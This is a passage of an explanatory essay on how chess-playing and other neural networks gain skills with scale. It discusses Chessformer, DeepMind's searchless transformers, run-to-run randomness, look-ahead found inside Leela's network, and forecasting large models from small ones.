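Among larger networks, Chessformer, the design behind Maia-3, achieved a higher rating than DeepMind's largest network with far less computation per move. The 191-million-parameter version that Monroe and colleagues trained for strength reached a rating of 2374 with 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, while DeepMind's network reached 2299 with 427 billion.

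Chessformer's main innovation is to adjust attention between squares to suit the position. A bishop can travel between opposite corners of the board in one move, but an ordinary transformer has to learn such relations with little help from its design. Chessformer first compresses the whole board into a short summary. It then combines patterns learned in training to compute a table from this summary, with a number for every pair of squares. It adds these numbers to the usual attention scores, which reflect what stands on the squares. In an example from Monroe and colleagues, White has a rook on c1 and Black has a pinned knight on c5. The table has higher numbers for squares a rook's move away, the usual scores are higher for important pieces, and together they direct attention to the knight. The table can change during the game as the position changes. In one part of the network, it covers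 many kinds of movement early on and mostly king moves in the endgame.

The 56-fold difference in operations overstates the effect of this innovation. DeepMind's network runs 20 times per move and Chessformer runs once, which accounts for most of the difference. Per run, the difference is less than threefold. The networks also differ in their training data and input. Chessformer trained on games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself with search, and its input includes the previous seven positions. Finally, operations per move measure the computation needed to use a network and don't indicate how much was needed to train it.

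A controlled test gives a smaller figure. Monroe and colleagues trained networks of about 4 million parameters that differed only in how they represented the relations between squares. Geometric attention beat the simplest method by 83 Elo points and by 3.2 percentage points on puzzles. With geometric attention, a network could match one that used the simplest method with about 60% of the parameters and computation. Monroe and Chalmers had found a similar effect with an older technique, which improved move prediction slightly more than doubling the network's size did.

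Monroe and colleagues also argue that DeepMind's network treats the board as a line of squares and weakens attention between opposite corners. That would follow from the position encoding they attribute to it, but *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a different, learned encoding with no built-in preference for neighbouring squares. This part of their explanation is therefore probably wrong, although the controlled test doesn't depend on it.

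### Changing one ingredient at a time

The DeepMind group compared versions of a 9-million-parameter network, changing one part of the setup at a time. The standard version, trained on 1 million games, solved 83.3% of the puzzles.

| Change to the recipe | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Positions appear as often as in real games | 49.9% |
| Convolutional network instead of a transformer | 17.3% |
| Stockfish spends 0.05 seconds on each label instead of 0.5 | 84.0% |

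Training on the natural mix of positions lowers the puzzle score by more than most increases in size could make up for. In the main DeepMind networks, the share of failed puzzles fell by 45% with each tenfold increase in parameters. If the same rate held here, a network trained on the natural mix would need about 70 times the parameters to get back to solving 83.3% of the puzzles. This is a rough extrapolation, and more parameters might not help at all if the problem is a lack of variety, as the group suspects. Common opening positions make up much of the natural mix, while the test puzzles come mostly from later in the game.

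The convolutional network's result doesn't show that such networks are bad at chess, even at 9 million parameters. Networks of this type build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of squares. The group did not tune theirs, and fed it the board as a single layer of numbers. Leela Chess Zero's convolutional policy network, the product of years of work on this type, solves 88.6% of the same puzzles, 71 percentage points more.

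Networks trained on action-values outperform those trained on state-values when both learn from the same games, but not when both learn from the same number of labeled examples. Action-value training therefore lowers the scale required for a given strength only if scale is measured in games.

Giving Stockfish ten times as long for each label made no visible difference, so the quality of its labels evidently wasn't what limited a network of this size.

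A little further training can raise a network's score, and carry it past a threshold it was already close to, without any change in size. Miłosz and colleagues let a strong searchless network play itself for about 2,000 training steps. This raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% and left its playing strength about the same. The gains came on puzzles the network had nearly solved. In 71% of the original network's failures, the right move had been its second choice. The extra training recovered none of the solutions to which the network had given a probability below about 5%.

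### How one learning rate can produce a false threshold

Badanin searched for good training settings for a different chess transformer and found that the learning rate and dropout mattered more than size. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. In 55-minute test runs, increasing the model from 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters lowered the loss on new games from 4.96 to 4.42. Raising the learning rate and removing dropout at the larger size then lowered it to 3.67.

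The best learning rate for one network size can make training fail at another. At a rate of 0.001, the networks with 26 and 57 million parameters reached losses of 3.68 and 3.69, but training failed completely at 152 million. At 0.0006, the largest network trained normally. A researcher who used 0.001 throughout would have seen performance collapse between 57 and 152 million parameters and might have attributed this to chess itself. A rate unsuitable for the small networks could instead make an ability seem to appear at the larger size. DeepMind trained its three main networks with a single learning rate, so its curve is at some risk of such distortions.

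Size is also a poor guide to strength when networks are trained differently. In Badanin's test against the limited Stockfish, DeepMind's smallest network scored a rating of 2403, Maia-3 with 79 million parameters scored 2271, and a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on chess games, books and forum posts, scored 1731. The weakest of the three has about 300 times as many parameters as the strongest. The three were built for different purposes, and only DeepMind's network learned from an engine's evaluation of every move.

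### Whether recipes only shift the curve

All of this leaves room for an objection. Better recipes may act like a multiplier on size. If recipe B makes every parameter worth k parameters of recipe A, then

rating_B(N) = rating_A(k · N),

and on a logarithmic axis B's curve is simply A's curve moved to the left. The required scale for every level falls by the same factor k. Any break in the curve moves with it but doesn't disappear, so a family of well-trained networks would show the same break at smaller sizes. On this view, the required scale belongs to the recipe, but the shape of the growth belongs to the game.

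The comparison of geometric attention with simpler methods is compatible with a sideways shift of the curve, because it measures the multiplier at only one level of strength. The diffusion results are not compatible with one. The diffusion model is worse than the plain network with one layer and much better with 16, but a rising curve moved sideways never crosses itself. Nor can a sideways move turn a curve that peaks at 4 layers into one that is still rising at 16. The flatter lines that Neumann and Gros found after short training also differ in slope as well as position. Li and Jiang's result is weaker evidence against a sideways shift, since shifting a curve that gets steeper could produce the same pattern.

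Recipes can change how strength grows with scale, at least by making it level off earlier or later. None of these comparisons shows a recipe creating or removing a sudden jump in playing strength, but most include too few sizes to detect one.

An experiment could settle this for chess by training networks with two recipes, perhaps DeepMind's network with and without geometric attention, at six or more sizes, each twice as large as the last. Each size would need its own learning rate and several runs from different random starting values, and all the networks would have to play the same opponents. Playing strength could then be plotted against size for each recipe. If one curve matches the other when shifted sideways, changing the recipe only multiplies the size needed for a given strength. If both curves bend at the same strength but at different sizes, the bend probably comes from chess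 itself, and if only one bends, the bend comes from the recipe. ChessBench already supplies the data, and three runs at each of six sizes for both recipes would mean training 36 networks, plus the runs needed to choose the learning rates.

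## When a skill needs a minimum network size, and when chance decides

Two networks of the same size can end up with different skills even when they are trained the same way on the same data. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, and on some tasks this randomness determines whether a network ever learns a method that works. A jump in skill between two sizes may therefore be due to chance, or it may reflect a minimum size below which a network can't learn the skill, whatever its starting parameters and the order of its examples.

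### The smallest network that can learn a procedure

The minimum capacity for a procedure is the size of the smallest network that can learn it at all. Networks of that size may still fail to learn it most of the time, and networks may need to be much larger before they usually succeed. A network below the minimum may still be able to carry out the procedure if someone sets its parameters by hand.

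Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people have since built far smaller ones for AdderBoard, a public contest that lists trained and hand-coded networks separately. A hand-coded network proves that a design can represent addition, but not that training would find the right parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a transformer with 5 parameters, which got all 10,010 test additions right. Unless training can also find those five values, the smallest network that can learn addition has more than 5 parameters.

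The minimum capacity a skill requires depends on the training recipe. It is hard to measure because failed runs are only weak evidence that a network is too small. If 200 training runs at some size all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

### Two hundred attempts at the same addition task

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* is unusual in having enough training runs to distinguish what a network can learn from what it usually learns. The group, at Harvard University, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To do well, a network needs a method that works on longer numbers than those it trained on. The group made this easier by having the networks write the answer from the last digit to the first, as people do when they carry, and by adding markers that show which digits belong together.

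One series of networks had 1 to 12 layers with 8 attention heads per layer, and the other had 6 layers with 1 to 12 heads per layer. Each head computes its own attention weights in parallel with the other heads in its layer. The group trained 200 networks at every size.

At the smallest sizes, no network could add 40-digit numbers. Once the networks had 3 layers, or 2 heads per layer, some suddenly could. The networks then split into those that had clearly learned a general method and those that clearly had not, with few in between. The Harvard group takes these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. An appendix lists 2 layers among the depths with the clearest split, which conflicts with a minimum of 3. This may be a mix-up with another task.

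Above the minimum, the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size, and so did the accuracy of the successful ones. The average over all 200 runs also rose fairly smoothly. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. Someone who trains one network at each size will probably get the most common result each time, and so will see a jump well above the minimum.

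The group found examples of this in a second task, counting upwards from one number to another. They trained two series of networks that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One series jumped from failure to success between two sizes, while the other improved steadily.

The metric effect can't be the whole explanation for the two groups of runs, because they also appeared under a continuous measure, which changes only slightly when the network's probabilities change slightly. All-or-nothing scoring could have created the groups, since an addition counts as right only if every digit is. For the continuous measure, the researchers took the network's highest loss on any token of the correct answer to each problem, then averaged these losses over all problems. They used the highest loss because a single wrong digit spoils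 a sum, and an average over 40 digits would hide it.

Larger networks can also succeed less often. On the counting task, widening the networks over part of the range lowered the share of runs that learned to count beyond the lengths they had trained on, so average accuracy fell before rising again. The successful runs kept improving throughout. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the training lengths but failed beyond them at every width, so extra width evidently can't make up for a missing layer on this task.

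### The same split in larger language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the Harvard group imitated repeated training by starting from two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. They did this with 80 random replacements for each setting.

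When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 smaller models scored roughly 25% or better. The larger model needed a smaller share of exam questions, and all its runs scored around or above 25% with the 10% mixture. The smaller models' loss on the exam questions was also split, and a statistical test put the probability of a single group looking so divided below 0.1%. Their loss on ordinary training text showed no such split.

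These results are a weaker guide to normal training than the addition results, because all the runs started from the same pretrained model, apart from its last layers, and differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. But the results do show that the pattern isn't confined to tiny networks doing arithmetic.

Averaging over many runs removes the effect of luck, but a third task shows that the average can still jump. The group trained transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" All the questions in training fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct, or move the first one, which is wrong. In 80 runs with 3 layers, most networks scored around 70% on sentences where the rules differ, so they followed neither consistently. With 6 layers, most scored 100%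 and some scored 0%. The group also varied the share of other training sentences that favour the correct rule. At a share of 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80%.

### What one run per size can show about chess

Suppose that the chance of a chess network learning some skill rises steadily with its size:

| Parameters | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million | 30 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
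| Chance of learning the skill | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

A laboratory that trains one network at each of five sizes has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. This would look like a threshold, and it could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. The laboratory has a 41% chance of seeing a larger network fail after a smaller one has succeeded, which might look like a flaw in the recipe. In the remaining 2%, all five networks succeed or all five fail.

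Five runs at each size would usually be enough to tell whether 20% or 80% of networks learn a skill. Finding the minimum capacity takes many more, because at a size where 5% of runs succeed, a laboratory needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

How researchers combine runs also matters. Jones's Hex curves show only the best networks, which favours lucky runs and comes closer to showing what is possible. Neumann and Gros average six runs, which could make a split between runs look like a gradual change. Only one run is published for each main chess network, so we can't tell whether either method would change the shape of the DeepMind curve.

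The effect of luck on what a network learns is also harder to see in an overall rating than in the addition score, because chess draws on many skills and a network that fails to learn one of them may lose only a few points. To find a minimum capacity in chess, researchers would have to look for a particular procedure that some networks have and others lack.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

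Look-ahead is the best candidate for a skill that needs a minimum network size, because researchers have found signs of it in a chess network that plays without an external search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could examine what it stores about a particular square.

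In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook mates on h4. A network could pick the knight move because such sacrifices often work in similar positions. If it looks ahead, it should also hold information about the rook's later move to h4, and that information should affect its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with a method called activation patching:

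1. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice but barely affected a weaker network's.
2. They ran the network on both boards and recorded the numbers for every square after every layer.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced the numbers for one square after one layer with those from the changed board.
4. They measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

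A large fall means that the network relied on information stored at that square. In the middle layers, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destinations of the player's first and second moves, the most influential square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

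They also found an attention head that often carries information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single attention weight in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, caused a fall equivalent to one from 50% to 18%. They then trained a small separate program, called a probe, to read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It found the correct destination 92% of the time. A probe trained on a network with random parameters was right only 15% of the time, so the first probe wasn't just solving the puzzles itself.

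Together, the three tests are strong evidence that this network uses look-ahead in some positions. But those positions are far from typical, because Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only the 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller Leela network did not. They also tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

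*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and to alternative lines. A probe could still detect the player's fourth move, but with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) followed the computation through a newer Leela network and found largely separate, parallel pathways for different candidate moves. In one position with a mate in one, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper attributed this ranking to features that put too much weight on defending a pawn.

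Look-ahead may consist of several procedures rather than one. Cruz found that the attention head that carries information back to the first move matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and much less in other kinds of puzzle. In some kinds, no single head had a strong effect. If the network handles captures, quiet replies and mates by partly different means, smaller networks could acquire these one at a time. Each might have its own minimum capacity, so there might be no single size at which look-ahead as a whole appears.

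### Why strength by layer is not strength by size

The closest thing to a sudden gain in this line of work comes from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, in which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) measured how well Leela's network plays without its later layers. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given point, passed the intermediate output straight to the part of the network that picks the move, and held a tournament between these truncated versions.

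| Layers used | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (Elo) | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The first 6 layers add 642 points of playing strength, the next 6 add only 124, and the last 3 add 1,151. On a graph, an ability seems to appear suddenly after 12 layers.

But a truncated network differs from one trained with fewer layers. Training adjusted all 15 layers together so that the last one would produce a good move, and it did not favour having a good move ready after layer 8. The middle layers may be preparing information that only the later layers use to choose a move. A network trained with only 8 layers would learn to choose a move within those 8.

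The ratings show that a network's strength partway through its layers is no guide to the strength of a shallower network. Sandmann and colleagues set their rating scale by including a Leela network with its rating from DeepMind's tournament, so the two sets of ratings are roughly comparable. The Leela network truncated after 8 layers has a rating of 1028. DeepMind's smallest main network also has 8 layers, with only 9 million parameters in total, and has a rating of 2025. The two networks differ in training and design, but the gap is about 1,000 points.

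In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the player rating that Maia-3 takes as input from 700 to 2500, without changing any parameters. The attention heads that mattered for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) then lay 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper on average. The same caution applies to treating this as evidence that stronger play requires more layers. The shift occurs within one network of fixed size, and it doesn't seem to depend on how far ahead the solution lies, since it was about as large for mates in one as for mates in three.

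Jenner and colleagues used a smaller Leela network only to discard puzzles that were too easy. Its failure on the remaining puzzles doesn't show that it lacks look-ahead, because it might look ahead and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found this behaviour in the larger network. They collected 8,648 puzzles that some intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. The network showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the later layers replaced with a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

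So a network may acquire look-ahead at one size and begin to solve the corresponding puzzles only at a larger one. Puzzle accuracy could jump because of a change in which moves the network ranks highest, even if the network could already look ahead. None of these studies compares look-ahead across networks of different sizes, so look-ahead is a candidate for a skill that requires a minimum size, but there is no evidence yet that it does. Testing this would require training several networks at each of a range of sizes and applying the same patching and probing tests to all of them.

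### Graph search, where larger networks did not help

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Kim, He and co-authors, 2024) compares networks of different sizes on a simpler task than chess, using graphs made of points joined by one-way links. The network receives a list of links, a starting point and a goal, and has to name the next point on a path to the goal. As in chess, the right first step may depend on what lies several steps ahead, but there is no opponent.

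A transformer with 6 layers learned to find paths to a goal in a graph almost perfectly, but only when its training examples included many long paths and left no shortcuts, such as picking the point with the most links. When it was trained on graphs generated without these precautions, it did badly on goals that were further away.

The trained network searches from all points at once. For each point, it stores a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer can record that point 5 is reachable from point 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so k layers can cover up to 2^k steps. With this method, a path of 20 steps needs at least 5 layers, since 4 layers cover at most 16. The procedure itself therefore sets a minimum number of layers, which rises by only one when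 the length of the path doubles.

In practice, training usually failed well before the number of layers became the limit. Kim and He's group trained 14 networks for each graph size, all with 8 layers, and found that the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. They then fixed the graphs at 31 points and varied the network size, with four runs per size. Larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but were no quicker to find the full one. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but they still had difficulty with larger graphs. In one version of this experiment, larger networks learned from fewer examples but used more computation in total, because each example required much more.

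Larger networks succeeded more often at addition but apparently not at graph search. The graph search result is less certain because four runs per size could easily miss a moderate increase in the success rate. The group also used the same learning rate in all its experiments, which may have held the larger networks back. The group acknowledges that much larger networks might still learn to search.

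Networks may be able to learn chess more gradually than the graphs. The group designed its graphs so that rules of thumb would fail, so a network has little to build on until it finds the whole method. In chess, capturing an undefended piece is often right, and checking whether the opponent can recapture is better still. Each step towards proper look-ahead lowers the loss. This is a reason to expect fewer all-or-nothing results in chess, though nobody has tested it by training the same chess network many times.

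### How separate jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Even if networks learn some skills abruptly, their overall performance may improve smoothly, because different skills can appear at different sizes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the network learns each skill either completely or not at all. Some skills are useful much more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

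If the skills are numbered from the most to the least used, the share of examples that need skill k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each example needs just one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its examples from b to a. A network that has learned the first n skills still has the loss b on all examples that need a later one. Adding up their shares gives an average loss of approximately

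L = a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α).

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the size N of the network, and the part of the loss that can still be removed falls as N^(−α). The loss therefore follows a smooth power law even though each skill is learned abruptly. With α = 0.4, learning the thousandth skill removes only about 0.04% of the remaining removable loss, which is too little to see on a graph.

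The same reasoning applies to data. If a network must see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, rarer skills need larger datasets. The loss then falls as a power of the amount of data with exponent α/(α+1), which is smaller than the exponent for parameters.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that real networks can behave this way. It has 500 subtasks, and in each the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The researchers trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons and measured performance on each subtask separately. Each subtask had a rough minimum network size, below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The loss averaged over all subtasks fell along a power law as network size increased.

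The theory fits language models less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply between two model sizes. For most, it fell across several sizes, which is consistent with the theory only if many skills contribute to predicting one token. This makes the theory hard to refute, since both smooth and sharp curves can fit it. Michaud and colleagues concede that a gradual process might be the simpler explanation. They also warn that, without repeated runs, the sharp drops may just be noise.

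### Frequent positions in board games

Positions in board games occur with the uneven frequencies that this theory requires. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros studied networks that had learned Connect Four, Pentago, Checkers and Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a board. They ranked the positions from the networks' own games by frequency and found that a position's frequency was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Linguists call this pattern in word use Zipf's law.

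The pattern that Neumann and Gros observed in how often positions occur arises largely from the way games branch. If every position allows b moves, there are b possible positions after one move, b² after two, and b^d after d. With random play, each position after d moves comes up in one game out of b^d. When positions are ranked from most to least common, their frequency therefore falls with rank in about the proportion that Neumann and Gros found.

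Neumann and Gros found that networks evaluate frequent positions most accurately and rare ones least accurately, as the theory predicts, even though the most frequent positions come early in the game, where an ordinary solving program takes longest to work out who is winning. But the loss increased smoothly from frequent to rare positions, whereas the theory predicts a step, with low loss on everything the network has learned and high loss on the rest. They suggest that positions are not separate skills, since what a network learns from one position helps it in many others. The position frequencies also suggest this, because they fell with an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0, while the formula by Michaud and colleagues requires an exponent above 1.

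In Checkers and Oware, playing strength rose with network size and then fell. Both games tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, which therefore appear very often in the training data. The largest networks evaluated these late positions better but the more important early ones worse, so they played worse overall.

This study supports the idea that frequency affects what a network learns first, but it found no sign of separate jumps. It also didn't include chess. The DeepMind group trained its main chess networks on a dataset without duplicate positions, which removes most of the repetition of whole boards. Some patterns, such as a king shut in behind its own pawns, are still much more common than others.

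### An invented puzzle test with five bands

To see when separate jumps would remain hidden, suppose a chess test has five equal-sized bands of puzzles, from easy to hard. Each band depends on a different skill, and a network solves 5% of a band's puzzles without that skill and 95% with it.

| Parameters | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million | 30 million | 100 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
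| Band 1 | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Band 2 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Band 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Band 4 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Band 5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Whole test | 5% | 23% | 41% | 59% | 77% | 95% |

The overall score rises by 18 points at every step, an almost straight line on a logarithmic axis, even though every band jumps. Someone who saw only the overall score would have no reason to suspect these jumps.

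The result depends on the skills being learned at different sizes. If bands 3, 4 and 5 all required the same form of look-ahead, and networks learned it at 30 million parameters, the overall score would jump from 41% to 95% between 10 and 30 million. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, but acknowledge that a hierarchy, with some skills depending on others, might be more realistic. Look-ahead would probably help with many kinds of chess puzzle, so a threshold for it should be easier to notice than one for a narrow pattern.

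Chance can also make an abrupt gain look gradual when scores are averaged over many training runs. Suppose that 30% of networks learn the skill for band 3 at 10 million parameters, 80% at 30 million and all of them at 100 million. The average score on that band would be 5% at 3 million parameters, then 32%, 77% and 95% at the three larger sizes, even though each network would score about 5% or 95%. The overall scores of two networks with 30 million parameters could also differ by 18 points just because only one had learned the skill.

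The DeepMind results are weak evidence against such large differences. The three apparently identical runs of the 9-million-parameter network ended within about two points of each other in puzzle accuracy. But if half of all networks of that size learned a skill worth 18 points, three runs would all learn it or all miss it a quarter of the time, so the close agreement doesn't rule this out. Nor does it rule out a skill worth only one or two points, because the ordinary variation between runs would hide its effect. To detect such small effects, a laboratory would have to publish the results for each type of puzzle separately, with several networks at each size.

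## What small models can tell us about larger ones

DeepMind's three main chess networks are enough for a small forecasting exercise. Suppose DeepMind had trained only the networks with 9 and 136 million parameters, and someone had to predict how well one with 270 million would play. The calculations below illustrate this with the published figures. DeepMind made no such forecasts.

### Predicting the largest chess network

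A straight line through the ratings of the two smaller networks rises 198 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Extending it to the largest network gives a forecast of 2318, and that network's actual rating of 2299 is within the margin of error.

For puzzles, a natural assumption is that the share of failures falls as a power of size. It fell from 11.1% to 5.5% between the two smaller networks, which gives an exponent of −0.26 and a forecast of

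100% − 5.5% · (270/136)^(−0.26) ≈ 95.4%.

The largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. A prediction of no improvement would have been off by 40 rating points and by 0.9 percentage points on the puzzles. Both formulas came closer, but predicting the effect of doubling the size is an easy test.

### From the largest network to Stockfish

It is harder to say how large a searchless model would have to be to match the oracle, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports that the oracle had a rating of 2711 in the same tournament and solved 99.8% of the puzzles.

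The largest network is rated 412 points below Stockfish. If ratings kept rising by 198 points with each tenfold increase in network size, closing the gap would take a network about 120 times larger. At 134 points, the rate between the two larger networks, it would take one about 1,200 times larger. To match Stockfish on puzzles, the failure rate would have to fall from 4.6% to 0.2%, a factor of 23. If the failure rate scales as network size to the power −0.26, that would require a network 23^(1/0.26), or about 170,000, times larger.

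| Measure | Assumption | Times larger | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 198 points per tenfold | 120 | 32 billion |
| Rating | 134 points per tenfold | 1,200 | 320 billion |
| Puzzles | Stockfish solves 99.8% | 170,000 | 46 trillion |
| Puzzles | Stockfish solves 99.1% | 530 | 140 billion |

The last row uses the same networks and formula as the row above, but with the score that Ye and colleagues measured for Stockfish under the same time limit. A difference of 0.7 percentage points in the teacher's score changes the answer by a factor of more than 300.

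### Why a good short forecast can be useless at long range

The puzzle forecast is fragile because the scores are close to their ceiling. A failure rate of 0.2% is only 20 puzzles out of 10,000, so a handful of puzzles with a second good solution missing from the answer key could greatly change both the failure rate and the required size.

Having only three networks is just as serious a problem. The rate of 134 points per tenfold increase has a margin of error of 74 points. At the top of that range, matching Stockfish would take a network about 100 times larger, and at the bottom one several million times larger. The shape of the curve is also a guess. Suppose that 3% of the puzzles are out of reach for any network trained this way:

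failures = 3% + b · N^(−0.43),

where N is the number of parameters and b is a constant. Fitted to the two smaller networks, this formula predicts that the largest will solve 95.1% of the puzzles. The margin of error on a test of 10,000 puzzles is about 0.4 points, so the observed 95.4% can't rule it out. Yet if the formula is right, no network of any size will match Stockfish. Over a doubling in size, the two formulas differ by 0.3 points. At long range, one leads to 46 trillion parameters and the other to no answer at all.

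DeepMind also trained all three networks on the same 10 million games. Researchers who work on language models usually describe the loss of a model with N parameters and D training examples as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. If D is fixed, a larger network shrinks only the middle term, and the loss levels off at E + B/D^β. Even the smallest answer in the table, 32 billion parameters, means about two parameters for every action-value in the training data. A network in DeepMind's grid overfitted badly at that ratio. It repeated its data far more often than the main networks did, though, so the larger network might well escape that fate. But nothing in the three published results shows that it would keep gaining 198 points per tenfold increase.

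Finally, extrapolating in a straight line ignores the fact that the network learns by imitating Stockfish. If extended a little further, the line reaches 2935, the rating of Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position, at about 1,600 times the size of the largest network. The training data contains no evaluations of that quality. A network can sometimes average out random errors in the evaluations it learns from, but the DeepMind group thinks it unlikely that one trained this way would become much stronger than its oracle. The curve should therefore flatten somewhere near the oracle's rating, if not earlier, but we can't tell where from three networks that are all at least 400 points weaker.

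Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a similar pattern in language models of about the same sizes, with hundreds of training runs instead of three. They fitted a formula for the loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The forecast was accurate only after they searched extensively for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, the results followed no visible law. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and an accurate forecast required 256.

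This search mattered most for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If chess networks behave the same way, DeepMind's single learning rate may have held back its smallest network the most, in which case the estimate of 198 points per tenfold increase is too high.

Even well-tuned forecasts became unreliable beyond about a tenfold increase in model size. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent sets of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because a long forecast depends mostly on the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate from small models. When they compared two transformer designs, the design predicted to do better at large sizes depended on whether they required both formulas to have the same irreducible loss.

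### Predicting test scores from computation

Language models lack a standard measure of ability like the chess rating. Developers can forecast their training loss fairly well, but users care about downstream performance, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly.

The simplest method is to fit a curve for accuracy directly to training computation. It requires a family of models trained by one recipe at several scales. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

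−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the accuracy, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

Solving for Q gives exp(−A/C^α), the same S-shaped curve as for an answer that needs several correct tokens. If each tenfold increase in computation halves −log Q, accuracy would rise from 4% to 20%, 45%, 67% and then 82%. The first two results are enough to work out the others, although someone who saw only those two might expect accuracy to keep rising sharply.

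The group at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict results on twelve tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, but the error ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A formula with a break, which has more constants to fit, was off by 2.5 points on average.

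Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because noise in those runs disturbed the fit. Their method therefore needs models that can already do a little of the task. They also warn that forecasts become unreliable below a minimum amount of computation, which differs from test to test. The curve is also specific to a particular mix of training data. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, results on maths and code stayed at the level of guessing.

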